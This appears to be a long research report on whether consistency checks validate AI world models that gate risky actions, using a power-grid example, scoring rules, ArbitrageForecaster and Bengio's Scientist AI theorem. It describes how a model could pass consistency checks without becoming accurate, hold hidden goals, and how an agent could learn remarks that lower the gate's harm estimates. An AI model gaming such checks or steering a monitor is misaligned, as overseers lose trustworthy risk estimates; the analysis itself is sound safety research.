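We can infer little about a single answer from even a strong correlation between forecasters' average consistency and average accuracy. A forecaster who gave the true probabilities and one who used the reweighted distribution Q from the previous section would appear at almost the same point on a chart of consistency against accuracy, but only the second would allow the grid update.

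### Comparing answers within one model

A gate operator has one world model and wants to know which of its answers to trust. Potash's test of the total probability rule is closer to this situation because it compared answers from the same model, and every question had an exact solution.

In one question, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The model sees the sources' track records and learns how often careful and careless sources are right. From these figures, the probability that the plant closes is 11.4% if one particular source, the Gazette, is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The Gazette has a 25.8% chance of being careful, so the correct answer is

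0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The gap is the difference between the model's direct answer and the one calculated from its other answers.

In all seven models, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the gap was larger, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error for gaps above 0.5 log-odds units was 2.2 to 4.8 times the average for gaps of 0.1 or less. This comparison is based on only two large gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5.

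Potash notes that some of this correlation is arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The difficulty of the questions probably explains some of the rest. Some questions stated every probability, while others used words such as "usually". Across the models, the direct answers had an average error of 0.09 units of log-odds on the numerical questions and 0.69 on the verbal ones, where the gaps were also generally larger. A check could therefore correlate with accuracy by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it could not tell good answers from bad ones among the hard questions. Such a check would add little for a gate operator, who already knows that estimating the risk of a blackout is hard.

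Consistent answers could still be wrong. Where the gap was 0.1 or less, the average error in the direct answer ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds, depending on the model. For probabilities near 50%, that is about 5 to 10 percentage points.

Models with equal inconsistency could also differ in accuracy. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but their average errors were 0.41 and 0.73. Gemini's larger persistent gap may not explain the difference, because DeepSeek V4-Pro had a persistent gap almost as large and an average error of only 0.37.

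A large gap between the stated and calculated answers also did not show which was more accurate. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. For the grid, the size of the gap therefore does not establish whether the pathway's 1 in 10,000 or the stated 1 in 1,000,000 is the better estimate.

### Giving the same answer every time

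Repeatability is a simpler kind of consistency because a tester can ask the same question ten times and see whether the answer changes, without writing related questions. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether repeatable answers are also good ones when a language model has to put a probability into words.

Researchers gave nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates for events such as a flood or a severe drug reaction. Each list centred on one of ten levels of risk, from 5% to 95%. For each list, the model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The consistency score measured how often the model chose the same phrase when given the same list again. The calibration score measured whether the model chose stronger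 phrases for higher values, with a penalty for phrases it never used. It did not compare the phrases with how often events happen.

DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small model, scored 0.96 for consistency when describing likelihood but only 0.18 for calibration. Its phrases were repeatable but bore little relation to the risk. Qwen3 32B was less consistent, at 0.75, but much better calibrated, at 0.78. GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for consistency and 0.96 for calibration. When it described certainty instead, its consistency was still 1.00 but its calibration fell to 0.37. That low score is partly due to how certainty was defined, and it rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance of the underlying distribution instead.

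Across the nine models, the rank correlation between consistency and calibration scores works out at about 0.1 for likelihood and −0.1 for certainty. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but consistency was clearly a poor guide to calibration here. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made most models less consistent but slightly better calibrated.

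If a world model gives the grid blackout a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 ten times in a row, this shows only that its answer is stable. That stability helps the tester by making a real conflict with other answers easier to detect.

### How the Brier score treats rare events

Both comparisons between forecasters measured accuracy with the Brier score, which barely changes when a forecaster misjudges the probability of rare events. In the stock study, the best and worst models differed by about 0.02, which is two million times the 0.00000001 that the grid underestimate adds to the score per update. A forecaster could underestimate the probability of every catastrophe by a factor of a hundred and keep the same rank in either study.

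The Brier score can also rank a dangerous forecaster above a safe one. On average, it penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate equally if they miss the true probability by the same number of percentage points. An underestimate of a rare event can be off by at most the event's probability, while an overestimate can be off by much more. A forecast of zero therefore has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability, as Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*.

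*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) gives the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400, even though it treats a possible event as impossible. In the grid case, where the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a world model that answered zero would likewise get a better expected score than one that answered 1 in 4,000, but only the answer of 1 in 4,000 would block the update.

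Jewson recommends scoring forecasts by the likelihood they give to the actual outcomes. This is equivalent to the logarithmic score, which Serafini and colleagues also consider. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Comparisons under this score depend on the ratio between forecasts rather than the difference, so the expected penalty for the grid underestimate is about 0.00036 per update, compared with 0.00000001 under the Brier score.

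Suppose 30,000 equally risky updates cause one blackout. The logarithmic score then favors the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000 over the estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 by about 1.6, but the Brier score still favors the underestimate. If there is no blackout, both scores favor the underestimate, so changing the score does not remove the need to observe catastrophes.

The logarithmic score also has a weakness. A forecaster that assigns zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, however good its other forecasts are. A model that rounds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout down to zero would get that score after one blackout, and its score would not show the error before then.

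### Stronger models and extreme outcomes

Scores that ignore extreme outcomes can also misrepresent progress. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested models from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and ranked them by their general ability on standard benchmarks. The models read reports on simulated worlds from a strategy game and predicted how those worlds would develop. They estimated the probability of some events, such as whether a treasury would grow, and gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for quantities.

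Stronger models tended to have better Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between ability and accuracy. For the ranges, Merrill and colleagues used a score that adds up the Brier score over every cut-off value, so it includes the extremes. Stronger models tended to do worse on the longest forecasts, where the correlation was −0.42.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from the 90th-percentile forecasts. Stronger models identified a growth trend and extended it further, so their upper estimates were far too high when the trend broke. Merrill and colleagues reproduced this with simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined after a public-health measure. The correlation was −0.62 in those simulations, but +0.61 when steady growth was followed by a similar drop. The same pattern appeared in real data from 1,339 measles seasons in US states between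 1928 and 1962, where stronger models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones from about twelve weeks ahead.

Recognizing a danger did not always lead to an accurate forecast. The models recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when they were shown figures from past hyperinflations and asked about them directly. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could halt Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

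These errors differ from a dangerous underestimate in two ways. The upper estimates were too high, so a gate that relied on them would have blocked too many actions. And a model's 90th percentile marks a level with a forecast one-in-ten chance of being exceeded, which is common compared with a catastrophe. The study matters for consistency because it separates accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no forecasts from accuracy about extremes. If ability makes models both more consistent and better at yes-or-no forecasts, consistency will correlate with the Brier score, and it could do so even while the same models become worse at judging extremes. Merrill and colleagues did not test consistency, so nobody knows whether the more consistent models were among those that did worse.

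### What a study of rare harms would have to measure

To test whether consistency is evidence of an accurate harm estimate, researchers would need rare events with known probabilities. They could calculate these probabilities but could not get them from outcomes. Potash's method would work for rare events if the records implied probabilities such as 1 in 10,000 and if neither the questions nor the scoring excluded values near zero. A grid simulator could also provide the probabilities, as long as the world model had to estimate them from a description and could not run the simulator.

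The researchers would then have to score errors by their ratio to the truth. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating how often a language model produces a particular output, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They say a good score should penalize a tenfold error equally at every level of rarity, allow a heavier penalty for underestimates, remain finite when the estimate is zero, and be best in expectation when the estimate equals the truth.

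An existing measure called the Itakura–Saito loss meets all of these conditions except the one about zero. For a true probability P and an estimate q, it is

P/q − ln(P/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is correct. It is about 94 for a hundredfold underestimate, such as the one in the grid example, and about 3.6 for a hundredfold overestimate. It is infinite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a more general loss that includes a small constant to keep it finite. Their version also has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

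The choice of penalty for errors can change a study's result. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, their own method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. An older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Researchers studying a safety gate would have to choose a penalty that suits the gate before comparing consistency with accuracy.

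Experiments would also need to compare estimates from the same model on questions of similar difficulty. Otherwise, a correlation between consistency and accuracy could again reflect differences in the models' general ability or in the difficulty of the questions.

In Paleka and colleagues' experiment, the conditional check was a good guide to accuracy. The check tests whether the probability that two events both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. It catches a forecaster who answers 50% to everything, but misses one who gives zero to a blackout with or without a prior fault, because any probability of a fault times zero is zero. A check that exposes some habits on ordinary questions may therefore miss the ones that matter for catastrophes, so the study should include a forecaster who gives zero to anything alarming.

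A gate operator needs to know what share of the harm estimates that fall below the threshold and pass every check are dangerous underestimates. None of the experiments above measured this share, which is different from a correlation. If researchers examined 300 such estimates and found no dangerous underestimates, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% for questions of that kind.

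## Models trained to be consistent

The experiments above used ordinary forecasters, not models trained to pass the checks. If a developer trains a world model to be consistent, passing the checks becomes weaker evidence of accuracy, because training can remove a contradiction without correcting the mistake behind it.

In the grid pathway test, the harm estimate was 1 in 1,000,000, but the estimates for the three steps implied 1 in 10,000. Suppose the developer penalizes this gap, and training closes it by raising the harm estimate and lowering each of the three step estimates by the same factor, about 3.2. The answers now agree on a blackout probability of about 3.2 in 1,000,000. This is still below the gate's threshold, so the update passes, and the tester no longer has the contradiction that exposed the error.

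Every coherent set of answers has a violation score of zero, so a penalty based only on that score cannot favor the true probabilities over any other coherent set, including the reweighted distribution described earlier.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues tested what happens when a program corrects a forecaster's answers to make them consistent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, leaves the underlying model unchanged and handles each question in four steps:

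1. It writes related questions, such as the negation of the original.
2. It puts the original and the related questions to the model separately.
3. It finds the consistent answers that a trader would bet towards to make the largest guaranteed profit, as in the arbitrage score.
4. It returns the corrected answer to the original question.

For a negation or a paraphrase, the corrected answer is the average of the two implied probabilities, taken in log-odds. For the grid's complement check, that average equals the trader's price of about 1 in 100,000, which is roughly the gate's threshold and a tenth of the true probability.

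The corrected answers can still disagree with each other. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the first question, ArbitrageForecaster compares the first answer with the second and returns about 55%. For the second question, it compares the second answer with the third and returns about 65%.

Applying the program to its own output reduces such gaps. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the repeated corrections settle on values strictly between 0 and 1, violations of that check shrink to zero, but the values may still be inaccurate. For paraphrases, each round only averages over more wordings, which cannot remove a bias that persists across wordings.

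Repetition is also expensive. One round using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. Paleka and colleagues put the cost per question at about $0.02 for one round and $2,500 for four, even with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model. They therefore corrected for only three checks: negation, paraphrase and total probability.

The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds. All the rows except the last give average arbitrage scores, and lower is better in every row.

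| Measure | No correction | Corrected for negation | Corrected for paraphrase | Corrected for both | Corrected for total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Total probability | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Chained conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
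| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each correction improved results on the check it targeted, but correcting for negation more than doubled the violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. This may be because the averaging pulled many answers towards 50%, which would fit the pattern in the table, where a constant 50% fails only the two conditional checks. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the failure rate on the "and" check rose from 20% to 65%, and a constant 50% passes that check too.

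Correcting for total probability worked better, lowering the average violation on all ten checks and improving the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had expected this, because the correction makes the forecast account for a related event. But almost all the gain in accuracy came in the first round, and correcting for paraphrase improved accuracy nearly as much, perhaps by averaging out noise. They concluded that the corrections did not reliably improve accuracy or results on checks that the corrections did not target.

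### Checks kept out of training

When ArbitrageForecaster corrected for negation, the conditional checks acted as held-out checks because they played no part in training or correction. They exposed a problem that the negation and paraphrase scores did not show. This suggests holding out whole kinds of check, not just questions on new subjects. A model trained on pathways that start with storms may learn to make any chain of answers match its conclusion, including by lowering the probabilities it gives the steps. It would then also pass a test on pathways that start with software faults.

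Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency checks without becoming more accurate. They suggest choosing checks at random for each training question, or having an adversary write checks it expects the model to fail. For the grid, an adversary could search hundreds of pathways for one whose implied probability exceeds the threshold, and might find one the tester had not considered.

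However, the adversary can find only contradictions, so it won't detect that a model underestimates the probability of every pathway. If the adversary is a copy of the world model, it may also never test for a hazard that the model doesn't represent. Once the developer trains on the failures the adversary finds, those checks are no longer held out, so the final test needs new ones.

A held-out test can also become less reliable when a developer uses it to choose among models, even without training on it. Suppose every version of a world model omits the same hazard, but each has an independent 10% chance of passing anyway. If the developer trains 20 versions, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. The tester therefore needs to know how many versions failed before one passed.

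### Training towards the posterior

The strongest case for relying on consistency combines it with evidence about the world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues set the training target as the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset and a prior over causal theories. The training loss must be zero when the world model matches that posterior on every question and positive otherwise. The loss therefore has a single minimum, whereas a consistency penalty alone is equally low for every coherent distribution.

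Most of the dataset records that someone made a claim, not that the claim is true. For example, it might record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards. When the model explains why someone made a claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues intend this to stop the model from imitating people and picking up their goals.

They also require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it may teach the model to predict the effects of its answers but must never reward or select a model because of those effects. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between versions by how well they did after deployment. If the grid operator tried several versions and kept the one that blocked the fewest updates, that choice would break this condition and favor low harm estimates.

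The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses symmetry. If future outcomes are rearranged in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, the training must treat a model and its rearranged counterpart alike.

In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for "up" makes itself true. A model that satisfies the symmetry must treat positions above and below zero as mirror images, so if its forecasts push the number up from 5, they must push it down from −5. Such a model cannot steer the number to 10 from every starting point, because it would have to push the number up from both 5 and −5. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image.

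The condition applies to the training process, so a partly trained model can still break the symmetry by making lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that such errors are unlikely to be dangerous.

### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns a world model whose answers pass through the log-odds gate described earlier. The gate limits each answer, and a second limit applies to the whole deployment because small increases can accumulate. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09 and the increases added up, the odds of harm would rise by a factor of about 8,100.

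A model is dangerous, in the paper's sense, if its gated answers would together raise the log-odds of harm above this second limit, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this comparison come from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that a gate using the posterior would stay within the limit, and note that someone must verify this for each deployment.

Both the gate and the definition of danger depend on hypothetical questions about what would happen if the system released or withheld an answer. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes ensuring that a model answers such questions accurately as still an open problem.

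The theorem sorts all possible models into narrow bands by their training loss and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous models in any band when training starts from random settings.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

At every step of training, the theorem gives

probability that the model is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

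If R_shell were 1 in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most 1 in a million. The limit holds because, in each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad times R_shell. This requires that training never reaches a group of models that had no chance of arising at the start.

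The theorem does not show that either quantity is small. R_shell may be small because serious harm would require many false assurances that fit together. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a network with random settings has almost no chance of making the many coordinated choices that a persistent goal requires. C_bad may be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a model for bringing about harm, so it could favor dangerous models only by accident.

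Bengio and colleagues illustrate the scale with a world model that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 initially healthy users, the model might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each user. If 1% of the models in a band made each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They say the 1% is only illustrative and the theorem does not assume independence.

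A model with a hidden goal of causing the grid blackout would have to lower its harm estimate, make its pathway answers match, and still predict ordinary faults well. Training would penalize the false answers and not reward the blackout, which is a good argument against hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, though it describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

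The paper also has a simpler fallback that does not use C_bad, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the model approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as a gate that uses the posterior. This result gives no protection against a model that is not yet close enough to the posterior.

### One assumption behind many errors

The figure of 10^−20,000 no longer applies if the errors have a common cause. Suppose 1% of the models in a band wrongly predict that slow, friendly persuasion never harms anyone. Each approves all 10,000 replies, so the dangerous share is at least 1%.

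The theorem's implications for such a model depend on whether the posterior has the same error. If the data contain no sign that friendly persuasion can be harmful, the posterior may give these replies a low probability of harm. The model then does not count as dangerous, because the definition uses the posterior's probabilities rather than the true ones. A grid model could therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem and still let the update through.

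If the posterior accounts for the hazard and the trained model does not, the model counts as dangerous, whether or not it has a hidden goal. The paper excludes "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" caused by too little data or computing power, but an honest mistake that pushes thousands of answers in the same direction is coordinated in its effects. It therefore remains within the theorem's scope, and R_shell has to be small enough to cover it.

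The paper considers a similar case, in which a model systematically misunderstands questions in a way that hides the harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that such models must be rare within their band and that training does not favor them. They also expect the misunderstanding to conflict with the model's answers to paraphrased and logically related questions. This last point is persuasive if the mistake contradicts something else the model has learned, but it is still in doubt whether such models are rare.

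An appendix to the paper shows how much a common cause matters. It uses m, the effective number of independent errors that must occur together to cause the harm, and d, which is roughly the number of questions the model can answer. In the simplest case, a model's errors point in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, and m of those dimensions matter for the harm. The share of the total squared error in those m dimensions is then m/d on average. For any v above that average, the chance that the share is at least v is no more than

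exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))]), where b = m/d.

Suppose d is a million, and the harm occurs when the share is at least four times its average. If m is 100, the formula limits the chance of harm to about 10^−55. If m is 1, the limit is 28%, and the actual chance is about 5%. A single wrong assumption that causes every error corresponds to a small m, so the high dimension gives little protection against it.

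According to the appendix, the protection can also collapse if harmful errors barely affect the training loss. Underestimates of rare harms may be such errors. The paper does not specify a loss, but if the loss is based on the logarithmic score, the grid underestimate adds only the 0.00036 calculated earlier to the expected loss on that question. The same shift in log-odds for an event with a 50% probability adds about 1.6, roughly 4,500 times as much.

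Bengio and colleagues require harm questions to have a minimum weight in training. If that weight were 1%, a model that predicted a 1 in a million chance for every harm with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 would add less than 0.000004 to its overall loss. A developer could reduce this problem by giving harm questions more weight or by using a loss that penalizes errors by the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities.

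Training might favor the same mistake in many models without rewarding harm. The rule "protection systems work" fits almost every record in a maintenance log. If a network learns such rules before their rare exceptions, most training runs could pass through a stage where the model predicts as if protection systems never fail, and C_bad would then be large. Bengio and colleagues accept that training can favor models for ordinary reasons such as fitting the data, but they expect any connection with danger to be accidental. The connection would be systematic if networks tend to learn common cases first.

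The log-odds gate can also be unsafe at the start of training, when a network with random settings might answer about 50% to everything. The gate compares the estimated probability of harm with and without release, so it stays open if both estimates are 50%. The appendix treats these answers as cautious because 50% is far above any sensible threshold for harm, but that doesn't close a gate that responds only to an increase. This may not matter when the model guards only its own answers, since an untrained model has no useful information to release. If it guarded the grid agent, however, it would let every update through, and a capable agent could cause harm without any coordination within the model. The paper leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work.

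Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly, but Bengio and colleagues suggest training models from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

The grid operator could adapt this test by using a simulator with a known hazard that the training data describes only indirectly. If each run had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the hazard, two or more misses in 20 runs would occur about 0.02% of the time. If ten runs missed it, a common cause would be a much better explanation than coincidence.

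### Criticism and replies

Critics had challenged the Scientist AI design before the theorem appeared. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that a system cannot identify the correct causal model from any amount of passive data unless it makes causal assumptions or takes actions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes usually come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system relying on what people have written would only index existing knowledge.

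In the 2026 paper's models, causes cannot come after their effects, and the mechanisms behind future events are the same as those behind past ones. These causal assumptions narrow the possibilities but may not settle how dangerous an action is. Suppose the grid operator has installed updates only in calm weather. The records would show few blackouts after updates, which could be because the updates are safe or because the weather was calm. Both explanations are coherent and fit the data, so the posterior's harm estimate for an update during a storm would depend heavily on the prior.

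The same post warns that a system without goals could still give dangerous advice. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. In LawZero's design, the gate is supposed to withhold such an answer, so this protection also depends on an accurate harm estimate.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026 for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late. In the interview, Bengio acknowledged that neural networks will always make mistakes and that a clever agent trained separately from its gate could find actions that the gate misjudges.

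Bengio's answer is to have the world model also estimate how uncertain each of its probabilities is, so that the gate can reject questions the model cannot answer reliably. This would help with questions that the model can identify as unfamiliar. But if the grid model wrongly assumed that the protection system always works, it could produce a low harm estimate with a narrow uncertainty range.

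## From tested questions to the actions the gate will judge

Suppose the grid operator's world model passes all 3,000 consistency checks in a test. The gate will rely on the model for updates that were not in the test. How far this result applies to those updates depends on how the tester chose the questions and how the agent chooses its updates.

### What a clean record shows

Let f be the chance that the model fails a randomly chosen check. If the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record over N tests is (1 − f)ᴺ. For small f this is close to e^(−fN), which falls to 5% when fN is about 3. If f were higher than that, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is below about

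3/N.

A clean record over 3,000 tests gives an upper limit of 0.1%, and lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests. Drug-safety researchers use the same "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they also apply it to subgroups, such as one age group.

Engineers use similar reasoning for nuclear reactors. They tested the computer system that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B reactor on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails in at most 1 of every 1,000 emergencies, according to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016). The paper's main assumptions are that the mix of tests matches the mix of real emergencies, that the tests are independent, and that the tester can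 detect every failure. The last two are realistic for a reactor because the software restarts from the same state each time and the right response is always to shut down.

Consistency tests meet these assumptions less well. Paleka and colleagues built their 3,000 checks for 2028 from only 900 questions. If checks that share a question tend to pass or fail together, the 3,000 count as closer to 900 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 0.3%. The grid operator might run 20 checks on each of 150 updates. If a model that misunderstands an update fails most of the checks on it, those 3,000 checks count as about 150 independent tests, and the limit is 2%. Missed violations also raise the limit. If a check catches only half of the violations it should find, 3,000 clean tests limit the violation rate to 0.2%.

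It may also be hard for a model to pass every test. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, but a bettor could still guarantee a profit of at least 0.01 per unit staked on 6 of 100 sets of its stock forecasts. One failure in N tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N.

The limit applies to how often the model fails the check, not to how far off its harm estimates are. A model that took all its answers from the reweighted distribution Q would pass 3 million checks, and the limit of one in a million would be correct, even if every one of its blackout estimates were a hundred times too low.

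### When deployment differs from the test

The gate's questions may come in different proportions from the tester's. Suppose the questions fall into several kinds, and no kind is more than w times as common in deployment as it was in the test. Each kind then contributes at most w times as many failures per question as it did in the test mix. The failure rate in deployment is therefore below

3w/N.

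If w is 10, a clean record over 3,000 tests gives a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%.

Bishop and Povyakalo derive this limit and apply it to a system that handles five classes of emergency. The system passes 3,000 tests, but only six of them, or 0.2%, belong to the rarest class. If that class grew to 10.2% of real emergencies, w would be 51 and the limit would rise from 0.1% to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because six tests without a failure show only that the failure rate for the class is below 39%, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%.

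Extra tests on rare classes are an easy remedy. With 300 more tests in the rarest class, a shift of ten percentage points towards any one class would multiply the limit by at most 2.3. With 300 more in every class, the limit would stay at 0.1%.

For a kind of question that the tester never asked, w is infinite and the test puts no limit on how often the model fails. If such questions make up 1% of the gate's work, they can add at most one percentage point to the overall failure rate. But the model could fail on all of them, and they may be questions about the most dangerous updates.

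### What test sets leave out

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that good results on a forecasting test may not carry over to real forecasting. One reason is that test questions are concentrated in certain subjects. Of 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a test for language models, 3,353 concerned security and defence, while only 98 concerned the environment and energy. Of the security and defence questions, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts.

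If a gate judged only energy questions, those 98 would make up 1.5% of the test but represent everything the gate judged, so w would be about 65. Even if a model passed a consistency check on all 6,402 questions, the limit would be 3 × 65/6,402, or about 3%, the same as from the 98 questions alone. More than half of the 98 came from one database, and the questions from databases followed a few fixed templates, so the 98 may provide less evidence than 98 independent tests would.

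One event can also decide many answers. A large share of political and economic questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain had roughly an even chance of doing very well on all of them. When researchers compare many forecasters, the top one may just have guessed right. That forecaster could also be perfectly consistent, because every forecast would follow from the same assumption, and more questions about 2025 would not expose the guess. The 2025 paper recommends testing on several separate periods. The grid operator could similarly use questions from several regions and seasons, although a model that predicts that protection systems will work everywhere would pass in all of them.

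The Brier score's insensitivity to rare events also distorts results on mixed test sets. The same paper points out that modest skill on questions with near-even odds can improve the overall score more than perfect foresight about rare events. An average pass rate has a similar flaw if few of the checks concern harm. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that such problems inflated published results, but argue that these problems make the results hard to trust.

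Testers also leave out some questions on purpose. For their 2024 consistency tests, Paleka and colleagues had a language model rate 2,000 combinations of questions by how relevant the questions were to each other, and kept the top 200 for each check. They did this to avoid unnatural questions, such as one about SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. This filtering is reasonable for comparing forecasters, but the results cover only the tenth of the combinations that the model rated most relevant.

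A new route to a catastrophe may connect subjects that seem unrelated. For example, many power grids use satellite time signals to synchronize their measurements, but a language model might give a low relevance rating to a question about the chance of a blackout if a navigation satellite develops a fault. The tester could keep a random sample of the low-rated questions and report their results separately.

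### The text around the question

A model can pass a check on a bare question and fail when the same question comes with other text. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their stock questions. The notes should not have affected the forecasts, but some made GPT-OSS-120B about ten times as incoherent, measured by guaranteed profit. The largest increases came from a note giving a gut feeling of "around 70%" and a note expressing optimism. Even a note about having had coffee that morning caused a significant increase.

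The gut-feeling note may have worked as an anchor. If a model shifts every answer towards 70%, its probabilities for an unlikely event and its complement will no longer add up to one.

Relevant information could also make the forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar got more coherent answers when they listed how often past returns had fallen in each range. The answers became much less coherent when they told the model to count the returns itself, or when they added a news headline about the company.

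The incoherence almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions about a stock in one query, which is another reason to ask related questions separately. For the same number of questions, sets whose answers had to add up exactly produced more guaranteed profit than looser sets, by about 0.001 for questions linking two stocks and 0.002 for questions linking two days.

These experiments used one model and one subject, so the effects may differ in size for a grid. They matter for a gate because the agent writes part of the text that the world model reads. A proposal might include the reason for the update, an engineer's comments and a remark that the last 400 updates caused no trouble. If the tester used only short questions without such text, the 3/N limit does not cover the gate's real prompts. An agent could also learn which remarks lower the harm estimate, even if its developers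 do not intend to deceive anyone.

### Random tests and directed searches

Fluri and colleagues' chess experiments show how much a test can miss when it picks its questions at random. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Nobody can say exactly what the right rating is, but some pairs of positions must have matching ratings:

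- Rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing if there are no pawns and no castling.
- Swapping the two players' positions changes nothing for the player to move.
- Playing the only legal move should not change the expected result.
- Playing the move that Leela itself considers best should not change it either.

The table shows how often the ratings differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions tested | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.75 |
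|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | Under 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0% |

A tester who had only swapped the players would have found Leela almost perfectly consistent. The checks' results may differ partly because of the positions used. The first check used positions without pawns, which are rare in expert games, so Fluri and colleagues generated them at random. The other three used positions from real games.

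Failures of the recommended-move check became rarer as Leela searched further ahead, but only slowly. Eight times as much search made them 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the size of the gap.

Fluri and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to look for failures. It started with 1,000 random positions, kept those with the largest rating gaps, combined and altered them, and repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting again. Over 50,000 positions, it found gaps above 0.75 in 0.09% of them, nine times as often as a random search of the same size. It found fewer small gaps than the random search because it selected for large ones.

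The random search found no gap above 1, so by the 3/N rule such gaps occur in at most about 0.006% of random positions. A second run of the genetic algorithm did find one, but the limit does not cover positions that an algorithm selected for their inconsistency.

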